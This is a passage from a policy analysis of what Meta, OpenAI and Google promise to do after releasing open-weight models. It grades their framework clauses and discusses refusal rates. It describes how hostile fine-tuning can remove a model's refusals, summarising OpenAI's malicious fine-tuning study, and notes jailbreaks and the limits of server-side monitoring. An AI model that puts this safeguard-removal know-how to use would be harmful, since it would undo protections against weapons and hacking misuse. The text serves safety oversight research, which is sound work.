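| Loss of control risk | "Moderate or lower" | "Moderate or lower" |
| Risk after mitigations, all three areas | "Moderate or lower" | "Moderate or lower" |
| Refusals on BioTIER (biological weapons) | 98.0% | 97.7% |
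| Refusals on chemical agents | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Cybench hacking exercises solved at the first attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% |

Muse Spark 1.2 followed in August and 1.3 on 2 September. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta would not say whether it would release the weights of 1.3. Six weeks later, Meta released the weights of a version of 1.2.

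PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by the Meta team behind PyTorch, software for building AI models, describes the open model as sharing its base model with 1.3. A base model is the product of the first and longest stage of training, before the developer teaches the model how to behave. Meta therefore released a model with the same base as 1.3, whose weights it had not agreed to release.

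### What Meta published on release day

Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open has five sentences on safety. In them, Meta mentioned the extra safety post-training and the thresholds. It also wrote that the results showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", but gave no risk ratings or scores. It directed readers to the model card for detailed results and described a full evaluation report as "available soon". A separate methodology report was already online, but Meta offered it as background to the benchmark scores.

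The statement about thresholds omits the model's risk rating before mitigations, which is the fact that matters most for open weights. Version 2 let Meta release a "high" model once mitigations had reduced the risk, but users can try to remove an open model's mitigations. Readers therefore need that rating as well as the result after mitigations.

Meta could argue that the model card was the update, though it treated the card and the full preparedness report as different documents and presumably had more to say in the longer one. A card would amount to a preparedness report if it covered everything Version 2 requires in one. For each risk area, Meta promised the risk assessment, the test results, the mitigations and the reasons for the release decision. It also promised results for comparable models, an account of who recommended the release, and any known problem that might make the tests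 a poor guide to real risks.

### Was the report late?

The clause sets no deadline beyond "promptly", but two other passages in version 2 are slightly more specific. For new Frontier AI releases, Meta promised a report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". A passage about limited trials before a launch also refers to the report "published alongside the model's closed or open release". Most people would not take "alongside" to mean a card on release day and a report later. Meta's best reply is that "in a timely manner" is the actual promise and that the other phrase only describes its usual practice.

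Meta's usual practice is itself a yardstick. If the April report came out on the date it carries, that was 20 days after Meta announced it. At the same pace, the report on Muse Spark Open would have appeared by 4 November. By 5 December, 51 days had passed since the release. (The April date might belong to a revised edition, in which case Meta was quicker than that.)

Meta says it did the evaluation before release and the report only writes it up. For a closed model, the report's date would therefore matter little.

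The order of events matters, however, once people have downloaded copies. In April an outside team found a handful of working jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them in Meta AI before launch. It could have fixed them just as easily afterwards, but it can't do that for Muse Spark Open, which other people have already copied and repackaged. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, for instance, is a converted copy on Hugging Face with short commands for running it at home. Scrutiny of the full report would therefore do the most good before Meta releases the weights, but version 2 doesn't require Meta to publish anything at that point.

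### Why a refusal rate says little about downloaded weights

Under Version 2, refusals count as a mitigation. Its example standard is a refusal rate of 80 per cent on BioTIER, or 40 per cent under attack. Both closed versions of Muse Spark scored well above 80 per cent. The 80 per cent standard is not trivial to meet, since in Meta's April tests GPT-5.4 refused 75.4 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 59.2 per cent.

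However, Meta measured the 98.0 per cent in April on the deployed system, meaning the model together with the safeguards that Meta runs around it. In the July report, Meta separated three configurations, which make the problem with open weights easier to see:

- Muse Spark 1.1 System is the model plus the safeguards around it in the API and Meta AI.
- Muse Spark 1.1 is the model alone. Meta calls it "unmitigated", but it can still refuse requests.
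- Muse Spark 1.1 Helpful is a variant without refusal training, which Meta uses to measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

Somebody who downloads an open model effectively gets the model alone, without the safeguards that run on Meta's servers. Those safeguards were a large part of the case for releasing the closed versions. For chemical and biological risks, Meta's April mitigations included ways to detect persistent misuse and to monitor the long-term behaviour of possible attackers, but neither works when the model runs on a machine that Meta can't monitor.

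The extra post-training addresses this loss. According to PyTorch, it was meant to make the model more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". This is sensible and should help against people who simply download the model and ask it for something dangerous.

Refusal training may not help against people who retrain the model. It changes how the model responds to a dangerous request, but the knowledge needed to answer can remain in the weights. Further training on examples of compliance can then reverse the change, moving the model towards the Helpful variant. Version 2 lists "fine-tuning models to be helpful-only (i.e., refusal-free)" among the methods for Meta's own capability tests. A model could therefore refuse 98 per cent of BioTIER requests on release day and hardly any after somebody has fine-tuned it.

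The 40 per cent standard would cover this only if the attacks included fine-tuning. In Version 2, Meta plans for attackers who write clever prompts against closed models, and for open weights it would "additionally consider adversaries capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". This suggests that an open model should still refuse or answer safely 40 per cent of the time after hostile fine-tuning, but Meta never states that requirement. It describes the attacks behind the 40 per cent figure only as a "typical" portfolio, and says it may raise the standard where a deployment increases the risk, without giving a figure for open releases.

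The size of Muse Spark Open offers some protection, because retraining it takes a lot of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up about 1.6 terabytes, and training needs a good deal more. The two Apple desktops in Meta's announcement have one terabyte of memory between them, which is enough to run a compressed copy but not to retrain the full model in the ordinary way. An attacker would probably have to rent data-centre hardware. Many people couldn't do that, but a single group that did could upload the retrained model for everyone else to run. The group wouldn't have to write the training software either, because on release day Meta's PyTorch team added support for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open to its training tool, TorchTitan. Legitimate users need such tools too, so this is not a criticism of Meta, but Meta should expect people to retrain the model.

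### How could an open Muse Spark have met the thresholds?

Both earlier versions of Muse Spark were rated "high" for chemical and biological risks before mitigations. In version 2 of its framework, Meta promised not to deploy such a model externally without "strong additional evidence" that its mitigations could withstand attack. If Muse Spark 1.2 is at least as capable as 1.1, a copy that doesn't refuse requests should also be "high". Yet Meta found that the open version met its thresholds. There are several possible explanations, some more reassuring than others.

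Meta may have made the open model less capable in dangerous areas, for example by leaving certain material out of its training data. This would be the most durable solution, since attackers would have to teach the model what it lacks. But Meta mentioned only post-training, and the open model shares its base model with 1.3, so anything left out of pretraining would be missing from 1.3 as well.

It is also possible that the new refusals survive fine-tuning, but Meta's announcement claimed only "strong safeguards". Refusals that survive fine-tuning would be an important research result, so Meta would probably have mentioned them.

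Or Meta may have decided that practical obstacles limit the risk. Version 2 allows it to consider the cost of misuse and whether an attacker could get computing power, restricted materials or a laboratory. This is a serious argument for biological weapons, because an attacker with instructions would still have to make the weapon. But an attacker also needed a laboratory in April and July, when Meta still rated the models "high" before mitigations.

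Finally, the newer framework may have different thresholds. If so, "met the thresholds" meant something different in October than in July, and the two statements can't be compared without reading both frameworks.

Under version 2, a model provisionally counts as "high" for cybersecurity if it solves at least 75 per cent of any category of simple hacking exercises within ten attempts. That rating stands until Meta has tested the model on harder exercises. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9 per cent of Cybench at the first attempt. On two much harder tests, Meta recorded scores of 0.8 per cent (ExploitGym) and 0.5 per cent (CyScenarioBench), while GPT-5.5 scored 14.8 and 26.0 per cent. These results suggest that Muse Spark 1.1 was still weak at realistic attacks, although Meta did not think it could rule out "high".

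For open-weight models, version 2 also requires Meta to measure hacking ability after fine-tuning. Those scores are worth looking for in October's documents because Meta built Muse Spark Open for coding and long tasks, and people skilled at training models may be able to turn those abilities towards hacking.

### What evidence would settle the question

The update clause in Meta's Superintelligence Scaling Framework applied on 15 October unless Meta had removed it by then. If Meta had removed it, a late report would not have broken the framework in force, but Meta would have dropped the promise within about six months of making it and just before it mattered most. Any such removal should appear in Meta's public change log, with a reason.

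If the clause survived, the next thing to check is the date of the full report. A report published within a few weeks of the release would satisfy the clause, at least on a generous reading of "promptly". If there was still no report on 5 December, Meta would have broken the clause unless the model card served the same purpose. Comparing the card with version 2's list of contents would settle that, starting with the rating before mitigations and the reasons for release.

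Meta could satisfy the update clause with a report that tested the open model only against clever prompts, because the clause doesn't specify any tests. But Meta separately promised to train a model further in the dangerous fields before publishing its weights, and the report should describe the results. Such testing is practical, since OpenAI ran hostile fine-tuning tests before it released gpt-oss. Meta also promised that its reports would list the attacks it used on its chemical and biological safeguards and justify the choice. A reader could check whether that list includes fine-tuning and, if so, what proportion of BioTIER requests the model still refused afterwards.

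Outsiders with enough hardware could run the same test on Muse Spark Open. If most of the refusals disappear and the model's abilities match those that earned Muse Spark 1.1 its "high" rating, Meta would have to explain why it considered the remaining risk "moderate or lower".

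## What does OpenAI promise about its gpt-oss models?

OpenAI has promised very little about what it will do after releasing its gpt-oss models. Before the release in August 2025, its researchers retrained the larger of the two models to be as dangerous as they could make it, and they published the results on release day. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open included no such results. But none of OpenAI's documents clearly requires it to repeat those tests on gpt-oss, and the only clause that plainly covers downloaded copies is an offer to receive complaints through a web form.

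OpenAI has not replaced the models. In spring 2026, OpenAI's Hugging Face page showed about 4.3 million downloads of the larger version and 7.4 million of the smaller.

### What OpenAI gives up at release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) does not promise to monitor the models or test them again. It warns that attackers could fine-tune the models to remove their refusals or make them more harmful, "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". It also says that some developers would need to add their own safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's hosted models.

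The licence also gives OpenAI little power over people who use the models. OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard licence whose copyright grant is irrevocable, whereas Meta can end a user's Llama 4 licence if they break its terms. OpenAI also has a gpt-oss usage policy. On its help page for the models, it invites people to report content that violates its policies, but gives no procedure for stopping a violator from using the weights. OpenAI also says it receives no data from models that people host themselves, unless they choose to share it.

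OpenAI indefinitely postponed the release of its gpt-oss models in July 2025 because of security concerns, then released them a few weeks later, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

### The malicious fine-tuning study

If a developer can do almost nothing after release, it makes sense to work out beforehand how much harm the model could do. OpenAI had already written this into its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025). Releasing the weights of an existing model is one of the changes that can bring it under the framework, and OpenAI gives fine-tuning as an example of how to test a model whose weights it will release.

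The framework has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, for example by giving novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it could create a new kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested the 120-billion-parameter model. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical skill, strong training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. It first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to close to zero and preserved the model's general abilities. It then trained the model for biology and, separately,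 for hacking. It left out AI self-improvement, the framework's third area, because the model was not close to "High" there and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

They compared the results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High". In biology, they also compared them with those of three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table combines their results with those in the model card.

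| Test | Result for the maliciously tuned model |
|---|---|
| Long answers about making biological threats | Above the expert baseline of about 20%; the released version scored 0 because it refused |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point above o3, but below the experts' consensus score of 80% |
| Finding faults in published laboratory protocols | Below o3 and the expert baseline of 54% |
| Finding faults in unpublished protocols | Below o3 and the expert baseline of 36.4%, but above the other open models |
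| Outside biology tests by SecureBio | Similar to o3, and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Professional-level hacking exercises | 3 points below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | 0%, like every other model tested |

The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders that oversees the framework, concluded that even the tuned model did not reach "High" in either area. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests another open model already scored about as well.

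The second conclusion depended partly on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the assessment, and OpenAI found them competitive with the tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become. That would make gpt-oss seem to add more risk than it did.

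OpenAI filtered some hazardous text out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of certain biology data. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on the biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. This result is discouraging for efforts to make open models safe by removing dangerous material from their training data.

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They saw a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the data and tests, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as highly urgent, and added a new test of laboratory troubleshooting as a result. It also published the other three urgent recommendations, with its reasons for rejecting them. One was to let the model make several attempts in every test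 and pick the best. OpenAI had partly tried this and expected little further gain.

This is more outside scrutiny than most developers have published about an open release. But the reviewers advised on a method, and OpenAI still decided whether to release the models.

### What would make the estimate out of date?

Despite its title, the study doesn't establish a true worst case. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treats any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because methods keep improving. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps. For example, it included no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their tools were simple, and splitting tasks among several agents might work better. Someone could also restore the material that OpenAI had filtered out.

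Cheaper computing also matters because it would let less wealthy groups afford repeated hacking attempts. The researchers estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 per cent of the professional hacking exercises. They thought this might be feasible for a well-funded group searching open-source code for flaws, but would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

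The models used for comparison are now out of date. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model only three points behind the best closed model on a general index in September 2026. An attacker can now start from much better open models than gpt-oss, and can also use them to prepare data or write training software. The absolute risk from gpt-oss has therefore probably risen since 2025, but gpt-oss probably adds less than it did then to the risk from other open models.

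Repeating the test would also show how far off the original estimate was, although OpenAI could reasonably argue that its safety staff have more urgent work than retesting an old model that attackers have less and less reason to choose. If the best methods of 2026 raised the model's scores by two points, OpenAI could put more trust in the same kind of test before its next open release, whereas a rise of twenty points would show that it needed a much larger safety margin.

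### Does any document require a repeat?

The closest clause in the Preparedness Framework is one sentence on testing. OpenAI writes that it monitors the field for changes in elicitation techniques (ways of drawing out a model's abilities) and will "reassess our evaluations as needed". This earns one point, for the kind of evidence. The clause leaves the timing to OpenAI, which could satisfy it by improving the tests it uses on future models.

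OpenAI's framework applies to a "new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. The release of the gpt-oss weights was such a deployment. If an outsider fine-tunes those weights a year later, OpenAI hasn't deployed anything, so this rule doesn't require it to reassess the model either.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework with firmer dates, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the new framework, OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update its reports on its "most capable frontier models". For models subject to the EU's AI Act, it will also carry out a new risk assessment and update the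 report "as appropriate" if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined".

These clauses probably don't cover gpt-oss, because the document applies only to models that the two laws class as frontier or systemic-risk models, and the laws rely mainly on the amount of computing used in training. In the model card, OpenAI reports that the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. Such a chip can do at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision most often used for training. Even at full speed the whole run would come to about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26. (The European Commission can also designate smaller models.)

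A larger open model from OpenAI might be covered, but with exceptions that are poorly suited to open weights. OpenAI will not consider the six-monthly update necessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". The published weights never change, and the document doesn't make clear whether improvements made by outsiders count as a change in capabilities. OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it has reason to believe that a model's risk has changed, but this wording does not require it to.

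### Clauses that assume OpenAI runs the model

The most detailed monitoring provisions in the Preparedness Framework are in an appendix of possible safeguards against malicious users, which OpenAI describes as illustrative. OpenAI could scan requests and answers for signs of harm, block harmful ones, pass cases to human reviewers, and ban people who break its rules. These measures all require the model to run on servers where OpenAI can see the traffic.

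*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes these safeguards for Astra, the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to monitor Astra's reasoning and automatically stop suspicious activity, apply stricter rules to risky accounts, and at first give only a small group of testers access for advanced security work. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed requests in a test of attempts to get round its safeguards. If OpenAI published the weights, Astra's tendency to refuse would be the only one of these protections to remain, and fine-tuning could remove it.

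OpenAI doesn't say so, but its framework would make it very hard to justify publishing the weights of a "High" model. Under the framework, OpenAI can argue that such a model is safe from malicious users because they can't get harmful help from it, because OpenAI would catch them, or because only trustworthy people have access. The last two arguments fail once anyone can download the model, and the gpt-oss study showed how easily the first can fail too. This restricts OpenAI's future open releases more than any of its post-release clauses do. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach "High", and write that developers will probably need new methods, such as training that resists tampering.

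Other clauses could in principle apply to open models. Under one, if OpenAI finds "reasonable evidence that our safeguards are not working as expected", it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. The clause scores three because the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, the finding is a trigger, and the review is a definite step. But the framework requires these safeguards only for models at "High" or above, and OpenAI rated gpt-oss below that. OpenAI also assumed before release that the model's refusals could easily be stripped out, so finding a way to do this would only confirm that assumption.

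The framework also covers risks of severe harm that develop rapidly. Staff "can request" that the Safety Advisory Group handle a report at once, and the group's chair should coordinate an immediate response with OpenAI's leadership. The clause doesn't mention public warnings, though this process could help OpenAI warn the public about a dangerous derivative.

The governance framework covers incident response in more detail. Under its response plan, OpenAI may learn of incidents from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press, and reviews of "on- or off-platform activity". "Off-platform" could include an attack with a downloaded model. Response teams then investigate the cause, scope and impact. The clause scores four points. It gets none for a deadline, because OpenAI refers only to those in applicable laws, and none for a public record, because OpenAI sends the reports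 to the authorities.

### When OpenAI will revise its frameworks

OpenAI promises to "review and potentially update" the Preparedness Framework at least once a year. A review was therefore due by 15 April 2026. OpenAI may well have reviewed it and changed nothing, but it doesn't have to publish anything in that case, so outsiders can't tell whether the review took place. Meta's equivalent clause is easier to check because it requires a new version every year.

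In the same version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached "Critical". It also committed to halting further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a "Critical" standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra and was pausing any work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls. When it confirmed the rating on 1 September, the words "Preparedness Framework" in its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

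OpenAI therefore appears to have reached "Critical" without making the update it had expected to make. It could reply that it specified the necessary safeguards elsewhere, and it did delay parts of Astra's development while it strengthened them. "Expect to" is also weak wording. Still, Astra is the best available evidence of how OpenAI treats its softer promises. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of version 2, had anticipated part of the problem, objecting that the sections on safeguards generally leave out how sure OpenAI must be that they work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

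The governance framework has tighter rules for its own revision. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least every twelve months, and its legal department will weigh factors such as changes in model capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. OpenAI will publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

### Requirements can also go down

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "could adjust" the safeguards it requires, making them weaker, if another developer releases a "High" or "Critical" system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

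The reasoning is fairly strong when the rival's model is open. If anyone can already download a model that helps with a biological attack, strict limits on a similar model from OpenAI will stop few attackers and inconvenience many legitimate users. The public acknowledgement is also valuable, because OpenAI couldn't quietly lower its standards without breaking the framework.

But the clause works badly if OpenAI uses it to publish weights. Suppose a rival releases a "High" model with weak refusals, and OpenAI responds with an open model that refuses more often. OpenAI's model is more protective on release day, but the difference may be gone after outsiders fine-tune it for a week. Each release also gives the next developer a reason to relax its safeguards. Wallace and colleagues warn about a similar problem, in which a series of open releases together pushes capabilities to "High" or "Critical"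 although no single release adds much. They recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as the risk a release adds.

The framework has some protection against such drift. OpenAI defines the "High" threshold for biology by comparison with the tools available in 2021, so, as in version 2 of Meta's framework, newer open models don't make the next one look less dangerous. They can affect only the safeguards OpenAI requires once a model reaches the threshold.

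OpenAI didn't need this clause for gpt-oss because it had rated the models below "High". But it used similar reasoning when it compared them with other open models, and the arrival of Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking strengthened its case for release.

### Contests and classifiers in place of monitoring

OpenAI can't monitor downloaded copies of gpt-oss, but it has given other people some ways to test and supervise them. One is public red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave and report what they find. OpenAI held a red-teaming challenge for gpt-oss, and its Preparedness Framework lists public jailbreak bounties as one way to measure a model's robustness. These contests can uncover problems that a company's own staff miss, but after one ends, the framework doesn't require OpenAI to hold another when better attack methods appear.

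The other main substitute is software. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open models that classify messages using a safety policy written by whoever runs them. A company that hosts gpt-oss for customers could use one to filter requests and answers, much as OpenAI does in its own products. OpenAI also avoided training gpt-oss to make its written reasoning look harmless, partly so that developers could monitor that reasoning for misbehaviour.

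These tools are useful to a business that wants to prevent abuse of its service, but someone who runs gpt-oss at home to write malware will leave the classifier out. OpenAI also learns nothing from a classifier on another company's servers unless that company reports back, which the Apache licence doesn't require.

### Grades for OpenAI's clauses

The table covers the Preparedness Framework (PF), the Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) and the gpt-oss help page. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, unlike Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk, has only general oversight of the PF. A clause therefore gets the point for saying who acts only if the text assigns a specific task to the group or another named team.

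| Clause | Source | Kind | Reach | Verb | Points earned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track new elicitation methods and reassess evaluations | PF | Watching, reassessment | Unclear | Present tense | What is watched | 1 |
| Review safeguards that seem to be failing | PF | Reassessment | Unclear | "Will" | Who, trigger, action | 3 |
| Fast-track an urgent risk | PF | Reassessment | Unclear | "Can" | Who, action | 2 |
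| Monitor use and ban abusers | PF | Watching | Own products only | "Could" | What is watched, trigger, action | 3 |
| Review the framework every year | PF | Later-release | Unclear | "Will" | Who, trigger, action, deadline | 4 |
| Update the framework before a model is "Critical" | PF | Later-release | Unclear | "Expect to" | Trigger, action, public record | 3 |
| Relax safeguards after a rival's release | PF | Later-release | Unclear | "Could" | What is watched, trigger, action, public record | 4 |
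| Detect and investigate incidents | FGF | Watching | Unclear | Present tense | Who, what is watched, trigger, action | 4 |
| Reassess and update a report after a material change | FGF | Reassessment | Unclear | "Will" | Trigger, action | 2 |
| Decide every six months whether to update reports | FGF | Reassessment | Unclear | "Will" | Trigger, action, deadline | 3 |
| Run lighter tests when risk may have changed | FGF | Reassessment | Unclear | "May" | Trigger, action | 2 |
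| Assess the framework every year | FGF | Later-release | Unclear | "Will" | Who, what is watched, trigger, action, deadline | 5 |
| Publish material changes to the framework | FGF | Later-release | Unclear | "Will" | Who, trigger, action, deadline, public record | 5 |
| Accept reports about gpt-oss content | Help page | Watching | Downloaded copies | "Can" | What is watched | 1 |

The two highest-scoring clauses are about keeping a document up to date, and they are in a framework that probably doesn't apply to gpt-oss. The clause on reports about gpt-oss content scores one because OpenAI specifies what people can report. OpenAI says a team will review submissions, but it doesn't commit to replying, publishing what it learns or testing the model again.

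## What does Google promise about its Gemma models?

Google makes one direct promise to monitor how people use Gemma 4. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind writes that it remains committed to "monitoring downstream model usage". The team doesn't explain how it will do this or how it will respond to what it finds. Most of Google's advice on monitoring is for developers who build on Gemma. Google's safety framework probably doesn't cover Gemma.

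### Where the promises are

Gemma 4 is the current generation. Google released the first weights on 2 April 2026 and the technical report in July. Google DeepMind's Hugging Face model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, covers the largest model, which has 31 billion parameters. Older generations come with Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* and *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*. Google also refers developers to its Responsible Generative AI Toolkit for guidance.

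Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) deals with severe risks from the company's most capable models. The current version is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. It is the latest on Google DeepMind's own list, and Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, noted in September that Google had published nothing newer.

| Document | Wording that bears on monitoring | Who is to do it |
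|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 technical report | "Monitoring downstream model usage" | Google |
| Gemma 4 technical report | "Continuous monitoring" for bias | Developers |
| Gemma 4 model card | "Continuous monitoring" for bias | Nobody named |
| Gemma 4 model card | "Reporting mechanisms for users to flag misuse" | Users |
| Responsible Generative AI Toolkit | "Guidelines for responsible use", as the technical report puts it | Developers |
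| Terms of use (older models) | No duty to monitor, but a right to restrict use | Google, if it chooses |
| Prohibited use policy (older models) | A ban on letting others misuse the model | Users |
| Frontier Safety Framework | "Post-market monitoring" | Google |

### Who does the monitoring?

The model card's sentence on "continuous monitoring" is advice to other companies, so it isn't a post-release clause and gets no grade here. It begins "It's encouraged to perform continuous monitoring" and leaves out who should perform it, so a quick reader could take it for something Google will do. The technical report has nearly the same sentence but specifies developers: "We encourage developers to perform continuous monitoring".

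The advice also covers only bias. A developer who followed it would use test scores and human reviewers to check whether its product treats some people unfairly. These checks are worth doing, but they wouldn't reveal that somebody was using Gemma to write malware.

Google reasonably relies on developers to monitor Gemma, because it can't read the logs when they run the model on their own computers. If a hospital runs Gemma this way, only the hospital can notice a problem. But Google only encourages developers to monitor and doesn't ask them to report what they find, and the people most likely to misuse the model are the least likely to monitor themselves.

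Google's promise to monitor "downstream" use clearly covers downloaded copies, unlike most of the clauses graded so far. It still scores zero because Google doesn't specify a source of evidence, a team, a date or a response.

Google could keep this promise by doing almost anything, including counting downloads, which it already does. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), the announcement on its open source blog, put the total at more than 400 million on 2 April. The total had passed a billion by 20 August, an average of about four million downloads a day between those dates. Google reported "over 100,000" variants in April, and a news report in August still gave the figure as more than 100,000, which suggests that Google isn't publishing a careful count of them.

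Google can see more of how Gemma is used when it runs the model itself. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Dawid_M asked which rules applied to a home-made tool that used Gemma 4 through Google's API. The reply was that Google's API terms and a prohibited use policy applied, because the tool used Google's service and not downloaded weights. Google hasn't promised to publish what it learns about misuse from that service, although its findings would be relevant to downloaded copies of the same model.

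The card also mentions ways for users to report misuse. Like OpenAI's web form for gpt-oss, this clause earns one point, for specifying the kind of evidence. Google doesn't commit to reading the reports or acting on them.

### Can Google restrict a downloaded model "remotely"?

In the terms for older Gemma models, Google reserves the right to "restrict (remotely or otherwise)" any use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms. An archived copy of Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* from April 2024 contains the same wording. The right extends to derivatives and to services that run Gemma for customers.

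Google can't remotely switch off a downloaded file of weights, although this wording suggests it could. Nothing in the file contacts Google or checks for permission, and the model runs without an internet connection. Google could build a check into its own apps, but a user could load the same weights in another program.

The word "remotely" makes more sense for services. As with other open models, Google can close accounts on its own service and ask hosts and download sites to stop supplying the model. Google's *Gemma Model Card* for the first generation required people to log in to Hugging Face and accept the licence before getting the files, although the site approved requests immediately.

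Google's legal powers over Gemma are wider than its technical ones. Google may terminate the agreement with anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete every copy of Gemma and its derivatives. Anyone who passes Gemma on must include the same use restrictions in their agreement with the next user. Google also counts a model as a derivative if someone trained it on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma.

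Google may also update the prohibited use policy "from time to time". If researchers found that an old Gemma model was good at something dangerous, Google could add that use to the list of prohibited uses. A court would have to decide whether the new ban applied to people who had already downloaded the model.

Google's right to restrict use and its right to terminate each get one point for the action, as does Meta's power to end a Llama 4 licence.

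### What changed with Gemma 4

None of these rights applies to Gemma 4. On 1 April 2026, the day before the release, Google changed the terms to direct Gemma 4 users to a separate licence, Apache 2.0, which OpenAI also used for gpt-oss. Google presented the change as a benefit, saying developers would no longer have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service".

The old terms remain in force for earlier models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 model card*, for instance, still lists the Gemma licence. Google therefore has the most legal control over its weakest open models. On Terminal Bench Hard, a test of work on a computer's command line, the largest Gemma 3 model scored 4 per cent and the largest Gemma 4 model 36 per cent. Their ratings in competitive programming were 110 and 2150. (Gemma 4 had a reasoning mode switched on, which Gemma 3 lacks.)

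Losing the old terms probably reduces safety only slightly. Like Meta's, they were mainly useful against businesses. A business that sold access to an abusive derivative of Gemma 3 would have to take a letter from Google's lawyers seriously. If a business did the same with Gemma 4, Google would have to rely on some other law.

### Does the Frontier Safety Framework apply to Gemma?

Google limits the framework to "frontier AI models", which it defines as models with high-impact capabilities whose reasoning and agentic abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". Taken literally, this would cover Gemma 4, which easily outperforms Gemma 3, another Google model. Google more likely means its best models. The strongest in September was Gemini 4 Argon, which Google at first withheld from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*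 (2026). A Gemma model that fits on one good graphics card is presumably far behind it.

(The model card advertises "frontier-level performance at each size" for Gemma 4. That is a claim about how good the models are for their size, which is a much easier standard.)

Meta's first framework had the same weakness, since it never covered open models that trailed the best closed ones. Google writes only that it "may" run a quick check of origin, size and benchmark scores to find out whether models "not on the frontier" need a full assessment. Google could reasonably expect a Gemini model to reach each dangerous threshold first, which would tell its staff when to worry about the next Gemma, but it hasn't committed to acting on that warning.

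The technical report makes it less clear whether Google applies the framework to Gemma. The Gemma Team describes its safety testing as "upholding the commitments laid out in our Frontier Safety Framework", which suggests that Google does. However, the team cites the announcement of the 2024 edition, and Google had published three more editions by then. The framework also contains very few commitments that would apply to Gemma if it isn't a frontier model.

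Google DeepMind states in the Gemma 4 model card that the model "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations" as Gemini. The evaluations the company describes there cover child abuse material, dangerous advice, sexual content, hate speech and harassment. It reports "minimal policy violations" and large improvements over Gemma 3, but gives no figures. Neither the card nor the technical report includes results for biological weapons or hacking.

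Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on both, as well as on manipulation and loss of control, with sections on independent outside testing. It also has a section called "Post-Launch Monitoring and Account Enforcement". Argon needs a longer report because it is far more powerful than Gemma 4, but if Gemma 4 went through the same tests, Google could publish the scores with little effort.

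### What the framework requires after deployment

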